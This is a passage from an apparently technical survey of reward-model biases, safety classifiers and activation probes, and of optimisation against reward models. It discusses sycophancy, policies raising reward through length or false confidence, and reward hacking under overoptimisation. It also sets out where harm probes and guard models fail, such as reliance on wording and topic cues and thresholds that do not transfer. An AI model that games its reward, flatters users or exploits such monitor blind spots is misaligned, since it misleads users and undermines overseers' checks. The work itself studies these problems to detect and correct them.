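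**Recruitment wave.** All the responses in COMMUNITY came from one language model, so the reward models couldn't use its identity as a cue. They did poorly on unseen pairs from users with at most a secondary education. These users didn't differ from the others in their English or their topics, but nearly all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment, which was aimed at less educated people. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the models memorised a by-product of recruitment. Because education and recruitment wave overlap so much, the data can't separate their effects. These users may also have chosen between responses more randomly, in which case a model could memorise their choices in the training data but not predict their choices on new pairs.

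**Length and compliance.** On unseen pairs, the reward models did better when the chosen response was longer, more complex or more compliant with the request. When the chosen response was short or a refusal, they relied more on having seen the pair in training. A sparse autoencoder trained on differences between responses showed a similar pattern for PRISM. The most heavily memorised pairs tended to have brief chosen responses, some of them a single word.

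### How a corrected shortcut returns

A reward model can get every exception right in training and still apply the shortcut afterwards. Suppose, for example, that annotators chose the longer response in 60% of pairs, and length is the only feature that carries over from one pair to another. The best-fitting score gap in favour of the longer response is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. P, the probability the model gives to the annotators' choice, is then 0.60 where they chose the longer response and 0.40 for the exceptions, where they chose the shorter one.

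With further training, the network can memorise details of individual pairs, such as a name or an odd phrase, until P reaches 0.95 for all of them. M is now 0.35 for the pairs that follow the pattern and 0.55 for the exceptions. Accuracy on the training data is now perfect for both long and short responses. But a new pair doesn't contain the memorised details, so the gap of 0.4 in favour of the longer response determines the ranking again.

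Memorisation also weakens the training signal that would correct the shortcut. A pair's influence on training is proportional to 1 − P, which falls from 0.60 to 0.05 for an exception once the network has memorised it. Only the exceptions could have lowered the weight on length, and they now have little effect on it.

Reinforcement learning depends on how the reward model behaves on unseen pairs, because the policy generates new responses. A developer can check this without 25 training runs by holding out one group of users and sorting the pairs by whether the chosen response is shorter, refuses the request or comes from a weaker language model. A large difference between training and held-out accuracy within one of these categories would be evidence that the reward model memorised exceptions.

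### Exhaustive token search

Counterfactual memorisation can only reveal preferences that the dataset happens to test. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) looked for preferences without using a dataset. They had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens and Gemma's has about 256,000, including word fragments, pieces of code and emoji. Because the search covers every token, it is certain to find the highest- and lowest-scoring single-token answers.

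They chose ten models that ranked highly on RewardBench. The table gives their sizes in billions of parameters.

| Series | Built on Gemma 2 | Built on Llama 3, 3.1 or 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward | 27 (two versions) | 8 |
| QRM | 27 | 8 |
| GRM | 2 | 8 and 3 |
| URM | – | 8 |
| ArmoRM | – | 8 |

The two smallest GRM models came from the same developer, but the one built on Gemma scored "LOVE" highest and the one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest. The Gemma model's lowest scores went mainly to slurs and words for violence. The Llama model's went mainly to fragments of code, but its second-lowest went to "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues suspect that such words appear disproportionately in the rejected responses of safety data, and that the model therefore learns to penalise the words themselves. They didn't check the training data for this.

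Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. Even after the researchers controlled for how positive or negative each word was, this held for two of the ten models when the question asked for the "best" thing, five when it asked for the "greatest" and eight when it asked for the "worst". Language models give common words high probabilities, so the reward models may have kept some of what their backbones learned about word frequency.

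The 2025 study gave only weak evidence that the backbone shapes a reward model's other preferences. Models with the same backbone ranked the tokens more similarly, but so did models with similar positions on the RewardBench leaderboard. In a regression with both factors, the coefficient was 0.05 for a shared backbone and 0.69 for leaderboard position.

### Agency and communion

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, using the same ten reward models and a psychology dictionary that sorts words into two groups. Agency words, such as "success" and "freedom", concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships. They varied the wording of the question to get 27 prompts about the best thing and 27 about the worst.

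On the positive prompts, the Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and communion words lower. Both differences reversed on the negative prompts. This suggests that the models were not simply scoring certain words higher whatever the prompt, since that would have left the order unchanged.

The effect sizes (Cohen's d) were 0.40 to 0.43, so the group averages differed by about 0.4 standard deviations. If the values are normally distributed, the groups overlap a lot, and a random value from the higher group exceeds one from the lower group about 61% of the time. The Llama models also don't rank agency above communion overall. Their ten highest-scoring tokens included an average of 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, compared with 5 and 0 for the Gemma models.

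The 54 prompts are variations on two questions, so the comparison still rests on ten models. Three of the four Gemma models have 27 billion parameters, and none of the Llama models has more than 8 billion. Size or training data could explain some of the difference.

### Tracing the difference to pretraining

To test whether the difference predated the reward training, Christian and colleagues gave the same prompts to the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B and ranked 82 nouns by the log-probability each language model assigned them. On positive prompts, agency nouns ranked higher in Llama and communion nouns ranked higher in Gemma, and the pattern again reversed on negative prompts. The pretrained versions, without instruction tuning, showed the same pattern.

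They also compared the two language models across all the tokens that both vocabularies contain. In principle, the log-ratio of the models' probabilities works as an implicit reward for turning one model into the other. In practice, it gives huge values to tokens that neither model would ever write. The researchers therefore weighted it by the average of the two probabilities:

score = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

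where p is the probability under Gemma and q the probability under Llama. A token that goes from one in a trillion to one in a billion has a log-ratio of 6.9 but a score of only about 0.000000003. A token that goes from 0.2 to 0.6 has a log-ratio of 1.1 and a score of 0.44. To check the measure, they fine-tuned Gemma to favour ten words related to authority, and the ten highest-scoring tokens were exactly those words.

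For "the greatest thing ever", the token that scored highest for Llama relative to Gemma was "Freedom". "Love" ranked second to last, above only a formatting marker. The researchers repeated the comparison for all 21 pairings of three Gemma 2 models and seven Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" every time. The difference generally grew with model size.

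The language models therefore differed before anyone trained a reward model on them. How that difference reaches the reward head is still unknown, because a new head doesn't use the old matrix of token weights. The final hidden state may encode how expected a response is, and preference training may teach the head to reward expected responses because annotators usually prefer them. That would also explain the higher scores for common words.

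### How much preference data reduces the gap

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, with identical data and settings. When they trained on about 77,000 pairs from Skywork, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over about the first 4,000 of 9,578 training steps, and then stayed roughly constant.

Next, they varied the amount of data, using 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback. More data narrowed the gap, but removing most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs. Every run made two passes over its data, so the runs with more pairs also had more training steps. However, the gap in the Skywork run stopped shrinking long before the end, which suggests that extra steps on the same data wouldn't have been enough.

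The figure of 100,000 pairs isn't a general rule. A reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma one did, and it still differed from the Llama one with the largest amount of training data. The researchers also trained only low-rank adapters, which limit how much the backbone can change, so full fine-tuning might need less data.

The GRM models are an exception. Their developer trained them on more than 630,000 pairs, but the versions built on Gemma and Llama still differ strikingly. GRM training includes a regulariser that keeps the backbone able to generate text, and this may also preserve the backbone's original values. Christian and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't test it by training GRM models with and without the regulariser.

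Calling these preferences errors would be misleading, because there is no correct answer to whether love is greater than freedom. The preference data contain little information about such questions, so the reward model inherits the backbone's preferences. A developer who cares about these preferences has to collect preference pairs on the subject or compare several backbones before choosing one.

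### Whether one-word answers predict scores on full responses

The evidence that these results extend to ordinary responses is fairly weak. In the 2025 study, Christian and colleagues used a gradient-guided search to find longer high- and low-scoring answers from the smallest Gemma model. Some patterns recurred, including low scores for code fragments and certain identity terms. But many of the highest-scoring sequences were ungrammatical or full of emoji, and a search for extremes will find odd text whether or not the model scores normal paragraphs sensibly.

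The ten reward models also ranked more than 7,000 items from a website where visitors vote between pairs of people, things and concepts. The average rank correlation between two reward models was 0.55, so two models put a random pair of items in the same order about 78% of the time. The average correlation between a reward model and the website's visitors was 0.29, or the same order about 65% of the time. "Unconditional love" came first for five of the models, "Sports bra" for one and "Gödel, Escher, Bach" for another. The item names averaged only two words, so this barely tests how the models score longer responses.

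Single words and longer responses will probably give different results, because reward models train mostly on whole sentences and paragraphs and rarely see a word alone. In a longer response, the final hidden state also has to reflect accuracy, relevance, tone and much else, so a leaning towards "freedom" might not noticeably affect the score. But it could just as easily decide the ranking when two answers are otherwise about equally good.

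A direct test would be easy to run. A researcher could write two paragraphs of advice on whether to take a job in another city, matched for length and quality, with one emphasising independence and the other family. If the one-word results hold for paragraphs, Llama reward models should favour the first more than Gemma reward models do. Neither study ran this test or trained a policy, so the claim that inherited values reach finished chatbots through the reward model remains an inference.

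### What survives rewording

Evidence from full responses suggests that current reward models don't depend much on particular words. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs in which both responses were meant to be good, but only the chosen one met the needs of a particular user. Gemini-3-Flash wrote the chosen responses to follow a list of requirements and the rejected ones to avoid it, so reward models might have been able to tell them apart by style alone.

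To test this, they asked Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to rewrite every response with the same meaning but different vocabulary and syntax. The accuracy of six scalar reward models fell by at most 2.1 percentage points, and two improved slightly. Paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of Razin and colleagues' explicit reward models more, but those had trained on very few pairs.

Stable accuracy doesn't prove that a model still ranks each pair the same way. If paraphrasing turned 200 correct rankings into wrong ones and 200 wrong ones into correct ones, accuracy would stay the same. The share of pairs that kept their order would be a better measure. The baseline also needs checking. For the same models, accuracy on the original responses differs from the paper's main results by up to about 6.5 points, which is three times the largest effect of paraphrasing.

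As a second control, Ma and colleagues trained two simple classifiers to pick out the chosen response from style alone. One used the frequencies of 150 function words, such as "the" and "of", and reached an accuracy of 61% to 65%. The other used five measures, including length and punctuation, and reached 62% to 65%. The researchers conclude that style can't reliably separate the responses, but 65% is well above chance. Several of the reward models did no better, although the classifiers had the advantage of training on this benchmark.

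The controls mainly rule out dependence on exact wording, which is the weakness of implicit reward models. They don't rule out the shortcuts and inherited values described above. A paraphrase of a long response is usually long, and a paraphrased refusal is still a refusal. Similarly, a reward model that favours freedom over love will also score "liberty" above "affection". The paraphrase results do cast doubt on the idea that a full response gets a high score because it contains individual words the model scores highly.

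### Length and formatting

Length bias no longer always favours long responses. Fein and colleagues measured it on grade-school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a concise correct answer and a verbose correct answer. These averaged 184, 171 and 477 words respectively. A reward model without length bias should choose the correct answer over the wrong one equally often, whether the correct answer is concise or verbose.

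All five models tested failed this standard, but in different directions. An older model based on DeBERTa did no better than chance with concise answers and much better with verbose ones. Several newer models did worse when the correct answer was verbose, sometimes preferring a concise wrong answer. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

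The small models in the memorisation study still favoured longer responses, which fits this explanation, because PRISM and COMMUNITY hadn't been filtered in that way. A developer therefore has to measure the direction of the bias before correcting it, since a standard length penalty would make several of the newer models worse.

Formatting is just as easy to measure. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters for length, line breaks for paragraphs, pairs of asterisks for bold text, and exclamation marks. It also measures the share of the response's tokens that already appear in the prompt, since repeating the question can make an answer look relevant.

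A correlation between a formatting count, such as the number of bold markers, and the score isn't enough to show a bias, because well-organised answers may be better. The developer should change a response's formatting without changing its words, for instance by deleting the bold markers, and score it again. If the score changes by more than the gap between the scores of a right and a wrong answer, the policy will have an easy way to raise its reward through formatting.

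Fein and colleagues found a subtler stylistic bias, in which reward models score a response higher or lower depending on how closely it resembles the writing of particular language models. This bias was harder to correct by editing the reward head than the length bias was. The finding is consistent with the PRISM result that the identity of the model that wrote the response was important, which came from different reward models and a different method.

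### Sycophancy

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them, became widely known in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update because of it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) tests whether reward models encourage it. The test uses prompts in which the user states a mistaken or biased view. For each prompt, it samples 64 responses that agree with the user and 64 that correct the user, and scores them with the reward model. The sycophancy rate is the share of prompts on which the agreeing responses have the higher average score. The paper finds such prompts in several datasets and with several reward model designs.

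Averages can understate the problem because optimisation selects the highest-scoring responses. Suppose the agreeing responses have an average score of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 2, and the corrective ones have an average of 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The corrective responses score higher on average, but the best of 64 agreeing responses will typically score about 5.7 and the best of 64 corrective ones about 2.7. The paper therefore compares the upper tails as well as the averages.

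Written principles don't necessarily remove the bias. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), researchers had Google's Gemma judge responses according to the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. They then fitted a reward model that scores responses as a weighted sum of rubric items, and the weight on sycophancy came out positive. The bias was already in the labels, so training the reward model more accurately would only have reproduced it. A rubric-based model at least makes the problem visible, and a developer can force the weight to be zero or negative. When the researchers penalised sycophancy, all three language models' feedback on a text depended less on whether the user claimed to like or dislike it, even for types of text that weren't in the training data.

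In the memorisation study, by contrast, sycophancy features had little effect overall. One of these features was accepting the user's framing without question. Unseen pairs were harder for the reward models when only the chosen response did this, which suggests that the models leaned slightly against it. Accepting a framing is different from endorsing a false claim, so the two should have separate tests.

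### Correcting one bias at a time

A developer who finds a length bias will usually subtract it and run the length test again. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows why passing the second test isn't enough. Suppose the reward is quality + 0.3 × length + 0.2 × confidence. Subtracting the length term leaves the weight on confidence at 0.2, so an audit on a fixed set of responses shows that the length bias is gone and the confidence bias is no worse. But a policy that raised its reward mostly by writing more can now raise it by sounding more certain. The audit misses this harm because it appears only in the responses that the new policy writes.

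They tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama against a Skywork reward model, with and without a penalty for each token. Without the penalty, the policy's stated confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels. With it, responses became shorter, but the policy became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Some of this could be a direct effect of brevity, since hedging with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but" and working through a problem both use tokens.

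Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or lowers true quality, even if the auditor knows the true reward of every response in the set. The proof doesn't establish how often such cases occur, but none of the 30 published corrections they reviewed included the evidence needed to rule them out. They recommend optimising at least two different policies against the corrected reward model, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, then measuring changes in length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness together.

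## Setting a cut-off: safety classifiers and activation probes

A safety classifier has to classify each prompt or response on its own, whereas a reward model that guides training only has to rank responses correctly. Developers therefore train the classifier on single texts labelled harmful or harmless and choose a threshold score above which it flags a text.

### From a score to a decision

These labels fix the zero point of the scale, so a score r means the text has probability σ(r) of being harmful, and a score of 0 means 50%.

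That probability is only right if harmful texts are as common in use as in the training data. Suppose half the training texts are harmful, but only 1 in 1,000 texts the classifier sees in use is. Before seeing the score, the log-odds of harm are then ln(1/999) = −6.9 instead of 0, so the corrected probability is σ(r − 6.9). A text that scores 0 has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, and a text needs a score of 6.9 to reach 50%.

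The best threshold also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If missing a harmful text is 99 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the developer should flag every text with a probability of harm above 1%. In this example, those are the texts that score above 2.3.

In a simpler method, the developer scores a large sample of harmless texts and sets the threshold so that only 1% of them score above it. This doesn't rely on the probabilities, so it also works for an ordinary scalar reward model.

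### Two kinds of error

A classifier can miss a harmful text or flag a harmless one. The true-positive rate, or detection rate, is the share of harmful texts it flags. The false-positive rate, or false-alarm rate, is the share of harmless texts it flags. When the threshold is lowered, each rate either rises or stays the same.

The share of alarms that are correct depends on how common harmful outputs are, as well as on the detection and false-alarm rates. Suppose a classifier with 90% detection and a 1% false-alarm rate checks 100,000 outputs, of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful. It flags 90 of the 100 harmful outputs and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, or about 8%, are correct. Perfect detection would raise that share only to 9%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% instead would raise it to 47%.

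Researchers often summarise a classifier with a number that does not depend on a threshold, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect separation.

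AUROC thus measures ranking. It is close to the pairwise accuracy of a reward model but stricter, because it compares every harmful text with every harmless one. Suppose a classifier gives a harmful request about explosives a score of 5 and a harmless one 4, and gives a harmful request about passwords a score of 2 and a harmless one 1. It ranks both pairs correctly, but its AUROC is only 0.75 because the harmful password request scores below the harmless explosives request. Any threshold low enough to catch both harmful requests also blocks the harmless explosives request.

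### What AUROC leaves out

A filter on ordinary traffic has to work at a very low false-alarm rate, so only a small part of the ROC curve is relevant. If harmful and harmless scores both follow normal distributions with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.94 corresponds to a detection rate of about 45% at a 1% false-alarm rate, and the detection rate can be lower with real scores.

In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) measured both numbers for five classifiers on the same prompts. Three were guard models, which are separate language models trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. The other two were activation probes, which read the hidden states of the language model they protect.

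| Classifier | AUROC | Detection at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (guard, 7 billion parameters) | 0.998 | 99.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 (guard, 8 billion) | 0.994 | 93.2% |
| Llorente-Saguer's probe, mean over 12 models | 0.982 | 79.7% |
| Latent Guard (probe) | 0.959 | 57.6% |
| ShieldGemma (guard, 9 billion) | 0.939 | 30.4% |

ShieldGemma's result depends heavily on which harmless prompts are used. When these were everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset, ShieldGemma caught 80% to 95% of the harmful prompts, depending on their source. With harmless prompts from XSTest, which look dangerous but aren't ("How can I kill a Python process?"), it caught 15% to 31% of the same harmful prompts. ShieldGemma scores some XSTest prompts so high that holding false alarms to 1% requires a much higher threshold.

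XSTest has only 250 harmless prompts, so the two or three highest scores among them determine that threshold. But a few odd prompts can't explain the whole fall, because ShieldGemma's AUROC also dropped, from 0.99 to between 0.76 and 0.86. WildGuard still caught at least 97.5% of the harmful prompts from every source, so not all guard models have this weakness.

### Harmfulness as a direction in the hidden states

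Llorente-Saguer's simplest probe is a concept direction for harmfulness, fitted to the average hidden states of 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. Its mean AUROC was 0.975 across 12 models of 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters, and adjusting the direction to improve the ranking raised this to the 0.982 in the table. The probe worked equally well, to within 0.003, in versions of the models that no longer refuse harmful requests, so the models' internal representation of harmfulness evidently doesn't depend on their tendency to refuse.

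Such a direction can easily reflect an accidental feature of the data. Every harmful prompt in AdvBench, the dataset used for fitting, ends in a full stop, and almost none of the Alpaca prompts do. A classifier that used only the final punctuation reached an AUROC above 0.99, so Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before fitting anything.

The direction also depends on how the researcher reads the hidden states. One method takes the maximum of each coordinate over all the prompt's tokens, and another takes the state at the last token. The two methods gave directions about 73° apart, although both separated the prompts almost perfectly. Removing the last-token direction left the maximum-based probe as accurate as before, so there is no single harmfulness direction.

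A developer who updates the underlying model may want to keep the old probe. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and applied them unchanged to later models built from them. The direction between safe and unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUROC on XSTest changed by at most 0.027. As with a reward head, changes in the activations at right angles to the probe's weight vector don't affect its scores.

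Llorente-Saguer found an exception in Gemma 3, where instruction tuning rotated the direction by 73°. The base model's probe still had an AUROC of 0.922 on the tuned model, but at a 1% false-alarm rate it caught 17.5% of harmful prompts, compared with 75.1% for a probe fitted to the tuned model. Anyone who reuses a probe should therefore check its detection rate at the intended threshold.

### Two kinds of risk in agents

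Language models increasingly act as agents that send messages, edit files or make payments through software tools. An agent's action can be unsafe even if nothing in the conversation looks harmful. For example, an agent asked to review an invoice might pay it.

Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, compared this kind of risk, which they call unsafe tool use, with openly harmful content. For tool use, they compared pairs of records with identical messages and final actions, but one record in each pair lacked some information in the description of the tool that the agent called. Three guard models' verdict scores ranked these pairs no better than chance. But a direction fitted to the guards' hidden states ranked up to 94% of unseen pairs correctly, and up to 98% in general-purpose language models. When they made the same edit to the description of a tool that the agent never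 called, accuracy fell to near chance.

They fitted a second direction to pairs that differed in harmful content and found it nearly at right angles to the first. Two very noisy directions would also be nearly at right angles, so they split each set of pairs in half and fitted a direction to each half. The two directions for the same risk had a cosine of up to 0.81 in a Qwen model and 0.87 in a Llama model, while the cosine between directions for different risks stayed near zero in most layers. Each direction also ranked the other risk's pairs less accurately than its own.

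One linear probe can still cover both risks by giving weight to both directions. But it needs training examples of both, because training on one risk moves the weights in a direction that barely affects scores for the other. A probe trained only on harmful text is unlikely to detect an unauthorised payment.

The label "unsafe tool use" is broader than the pairs behind it, which all involve missing information in a tool's description, so the direction may not detect other kinds of misuse. Jiao and Anderson's larger test gives some reason for doubt. They measured F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are right, averaged over the safe and unsafe classes. After training on data from six agent-safety benchmarks, a linear probe on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 80.7 on unseen records, compared with 62.3 for the best guard.

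With each benchmark left out of training in turn, the probe averaged 62.6 and the guard 61.1. Most of the probe's earlier lead over the guard had come from training on the benchmarks it was tested on. On TraceSafe, the source of the tool-use pairs, the probe's score fell from 77.5 to 41.7, below the roughly 50 that random guessing would give with two equally common classes. A version of the probe that combined several layers averaged 65.7.

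### The case that probes follow wording

Probes often score well when they are trained and tested on the same dataset. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, trained small neural-network probes on the final hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B and reported F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84% on three safety datasets. They describe this as competitive with much larger guard models. However, they tested each probe only on the dataset that its training examples came from, and they took the guard models' scores from other papers.

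Wang, Wei and colleagues ran that test in *False Sense of Security* (2025). Their probes were at least 98% accurate within a dataset. The same kind of probe caught between 0% and 43% of the harmful prompts in two new collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. Simple classifiers that counted words and short phrases were nearly as accurate as the probes within a dataset, which suggested that the probes might be relying on the same cues.

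To test this, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o make harmful prompts harmless while keeping their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes wrongly flagged 63% to 92% of these rewrites. When GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless rewrites, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly. The researchers conclude that probes learn instructional phrasing and trigger words rather than harmfulness.

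Some of the probes clearly ranked prompts badly on new data, so the threshold was not the only problem. One probe on a 70-billion-parameter Llama caught 0.4% of AdvBench's harmful prompts while flagging about 5% of the harmless prompts in another dataset. Low accuracy on a set that contains only harmful prompts would not have been enough to show that the ranking had failed, because it measures the detection rate at one threshold. If all of a probe's scores had shifted down, it would catch fewer harmful prompts at that threshold but might still rank prompts well.

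The training data probably explain much of this. That probe's harmful examples came from a collection called ForbiddenQuestions and its harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of instructions. A probe could separate the two by recognising questions, and could then misclassify AdvBench's harmful prompts because they are instructions. The result is a good reason to distrust probes trained on such data, but it doesn't rule out a better signal of harmfulness in the hidden states.

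Wang and colleagues similarly argue that the language models understand harmfulness but the probes fail to use that understanding. Their evidence is that the models answered correctly 96.5% to 100% of the time when asked whether a prompt was harmful. But they asked only about the original prompts, on which counting words also works well. Asking about the harmless rewrites would have been a fairer comparison.

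### Later studies with controls

Later studies tried to remove the wording cues. Tsatsos used XSTest's safe and unsafe prompts, which share alarming words, and tested each probe on a type of prompt left out of its training. He gave the same task to classifiers that used only the prompt's words or characters. He also tested the probes on OR-Bench, a separate collection of toxic prompts and harmless prompts that sound harmful.

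*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) used 450 pairs of requests. Each pair had a harmful request and a legitimate one on the same topic, such as deploying malware and analysing it after an attack. Language models wrote the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed them by hand. He fitted probes to five models in the usual way, on AdvBench and Alpaca, and applied them unchanged to the pairs. The table shows AUROCs, with ranges across the models. The matched-pair rows use the main set of 70 pairs.

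| Test | Probes | Best text-only classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Tsatsos: XSTest, new prompt types | 0.878–0.931 | 0.728 |
| Tsatsos: OR-Bench | 0.669–0.840 | 0.640 |
| Schwarz: AdvBench against XSTest | 0.996–0.999 | 0.987 |
| Schwarz: matched pairs | 0.701–0.860 | 0.567 |
| Schwarz: matched pairs, after training on matched pairs | 0.980–0.995 | 0.955 |

The probes beat the text-only classifiers in every row, so the claim that they respond only to wording is too strong. The first row is the best evidence for this. But a word-count classifier trained on 450 prompts is a weak baseline, because it has no information about whether a Python process is a living thing. The comparison shows that the probes use some of the language model's information about meaning, but not that they detect harm.

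The third row is a reason for caution about XSTest, a popular test. Counting short strings of characters is almost enough to separate its harmless prompts from AdvBench, even though they are supposed to be difficult. Llorente-Saguer's probe also separated AdvBench from XSTest slightly more easily than from Alpaca. XSTest contains many questions and AdvBench contains instructions, so sentence form may again make them easy to tell apart.

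On matched pairs, Schwarz's probes ranked the harmful request above its twin in 83% to 93% of pairs. They failed as filters because the scores overlapped across topics, as in the example of explosives and passwords. At a threshold chosen to catch about 95% of harmful prompts in the original data, they caught 94% to 100% of the harmful twins but also blocked 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones. The same threshold had blocked at most 1.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts. More flexible classifiers trained on the same data blocked at most 21% of the legitimate twins but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

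Thresholds transferred poorly in Tsatsos's experiment too. A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones. At the default threshold of 0, the probes flagged at most 3% of everyday instructions but 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful.

Both sets of results suggest that a standard probe mostly detects whether a prompt is about a dangerous topic. The probe responds to meaning, but it does not reliably distinguish an attack from a legitimate request. This is to be expected, because the harmful prompts in its training data are about weapons and fraud and the harmless ones are about recipes and essays, so the probe can classify them correctly by topic alone.

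Training on matched pairs largely fixes this. The probes in the last row also reached 0.930 to 0.982 on two other sets of Schwarz's pairs. But text-only classifiers also did well after the same training, and adding the probes' predictions to theirs did not measurably improve the results. The language models that wrote the pairs may have used different words for attackers and defenders, so even matched pairs can reintroduce the wording problem.

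*Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) compares probes across the layers of two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The probes separated harmful prompts from easy harmless ones best in the early to middle layers, and from difficult harmless ones best in much later layers. The paper interprets this as a sign of a real semantic concept that needs more computation than a surface cue. The result is consistent with that interpretation, but the later layers could also be picking up longer or subtler patterns of wording.

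Given these disagreements, a developer should train on harmful and harmless texts on the same topics and in the same form, use a text-only classifier as a baseline, and include at least one test set from a different source. The developer should also reset the threshold using harmless texts that resemble the real traffic.

### Classifiers in deployed systems

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that informed the probes now running in user-facing versions of Gemini, the company's main language model. The researchers tested probes that detect attempts to misuse the model for cyber-attacks, and found that existing designs generalised poorly from short inputs to long ones. New designs handled long inputs, but the probes also needed varied training data to generalise broadly.

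A threshold that causes few false alarms on short inputs can cause many on long ones. Suppose a probe scores every token and flags the input if any score exceeds the threshold, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm at each token. If the errors are independent, the probe wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless inputs with 100 tokens and 63% of those with 100,000.

Kramár and colleagues got the best accuracy with little compute by pairing probes with prompted classifiers, which are language models given written instructions to judge the input. A probe needs little extra compute because it uses hidden states that the protected model has already computed. In Llorente-Saguer's measurements, a probe added about 4 milliseconds to a request, compared with 50 to 90 for a separate guard model.

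A second stage can help a lot in the base-rate example. Suppose a probe flags 95% of harmful outputs and 5% of harmless ones. A slower classifier then reads only the flagged outputs and confirms 95% of the harmful ones and 2% of the harmless ones. Together they catch 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless ones, so 47% of the final alarms are right instead of 8%. The slower classifier reads only about 5% of the traffic.

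This arithmetic assumes that the second classifier stays accurate on the outputs that the first got wrong. If both react to the same alarming words, the second will confirm most of the probe's mistakes. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) trained a linear probe on hidden states from all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4 and set the thresholds so that each system refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The errors of a probe and a separate classifier were more independent than those of two separate classifiers, and combining the probe with a separate classifier improved robustness and reduced costs.

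## Deciding how far to optimise against a reward model

A policy in training or a best-of-n sampler searches for responses that score highly, whereas a safety filter only scores the texts it receives. The search also finds responses whose scores are too high, so a developer has to decide how much searching to allow. They do this by choosing n for best-of-n sampling, or the KL divergence at which to stop reinforcement learning.

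### Why a search for high scores finds errors

A response's proxy reward U is the sum of its gold reward V and the reward model's error X. If V and X are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, responses with U = 4 have an average gold reward of 2 and an average error of 2. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule for other variances, which is that responses with proxy reward U have an average gold reward of U × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

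The average error grows with the score, so the gold reward rises less than the proxy reward. It still rises, because half of every extra point of proxy reward is real. This follows from the optimal policy, which multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(U/β) = e^(V/β) · e^(X/β), where β is the weight on the KL penalty. If the errors X are independent of the gold reward V, the policy favours good responses exactly as strongly as if it had trained on V alone with the same β. The errors only add KL divergence without raising the gold reward. In this example, the gold reward equals d, the square root of the KL divergence, while a perfect reward model would give 1.41d at the same KL divergence.

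So a falling gold reward must have another cause, which may be that the size of the errors depends on quality. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, describe a reward model that scores very good and very bad responses exactly but adds random errors, with a standard deviation of 2, to middling ones (those within 1 point of the average). The errors average zero at every level of quality, but responses that score above 1 have an average gold reward of 0.74, and responses that score above 3 have an average of only 0.34. This is because about 1 response in 20 is a middling one that scores above 3 because of its error, whereas only 1 in 740 has a gold reward that high.

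(Kwa and colleagues say the average tends to 0 as the cut-off rises. By direct calculation it bottoms out at about 0.3 and then creeps up towards 1, because the better middling responses need less luck. Their point survives, since no amount of selection gets the average above 1.)

The other possibility is that the policy starts producing kinds of response that were rare in the reward model's training data. Wang and colleagues argue in their survey of reward hacking that strong optimisation has this effect. For example, if longer answers were better throughout those data, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores well past the lengths at which that was true. Gao and colleagues think this is the main reason for the declines they measured, but they didn't test that directly. The example with middling responses shows that a decline can happen without any unfamiliar responses.

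### The 2022 curves and their peaks

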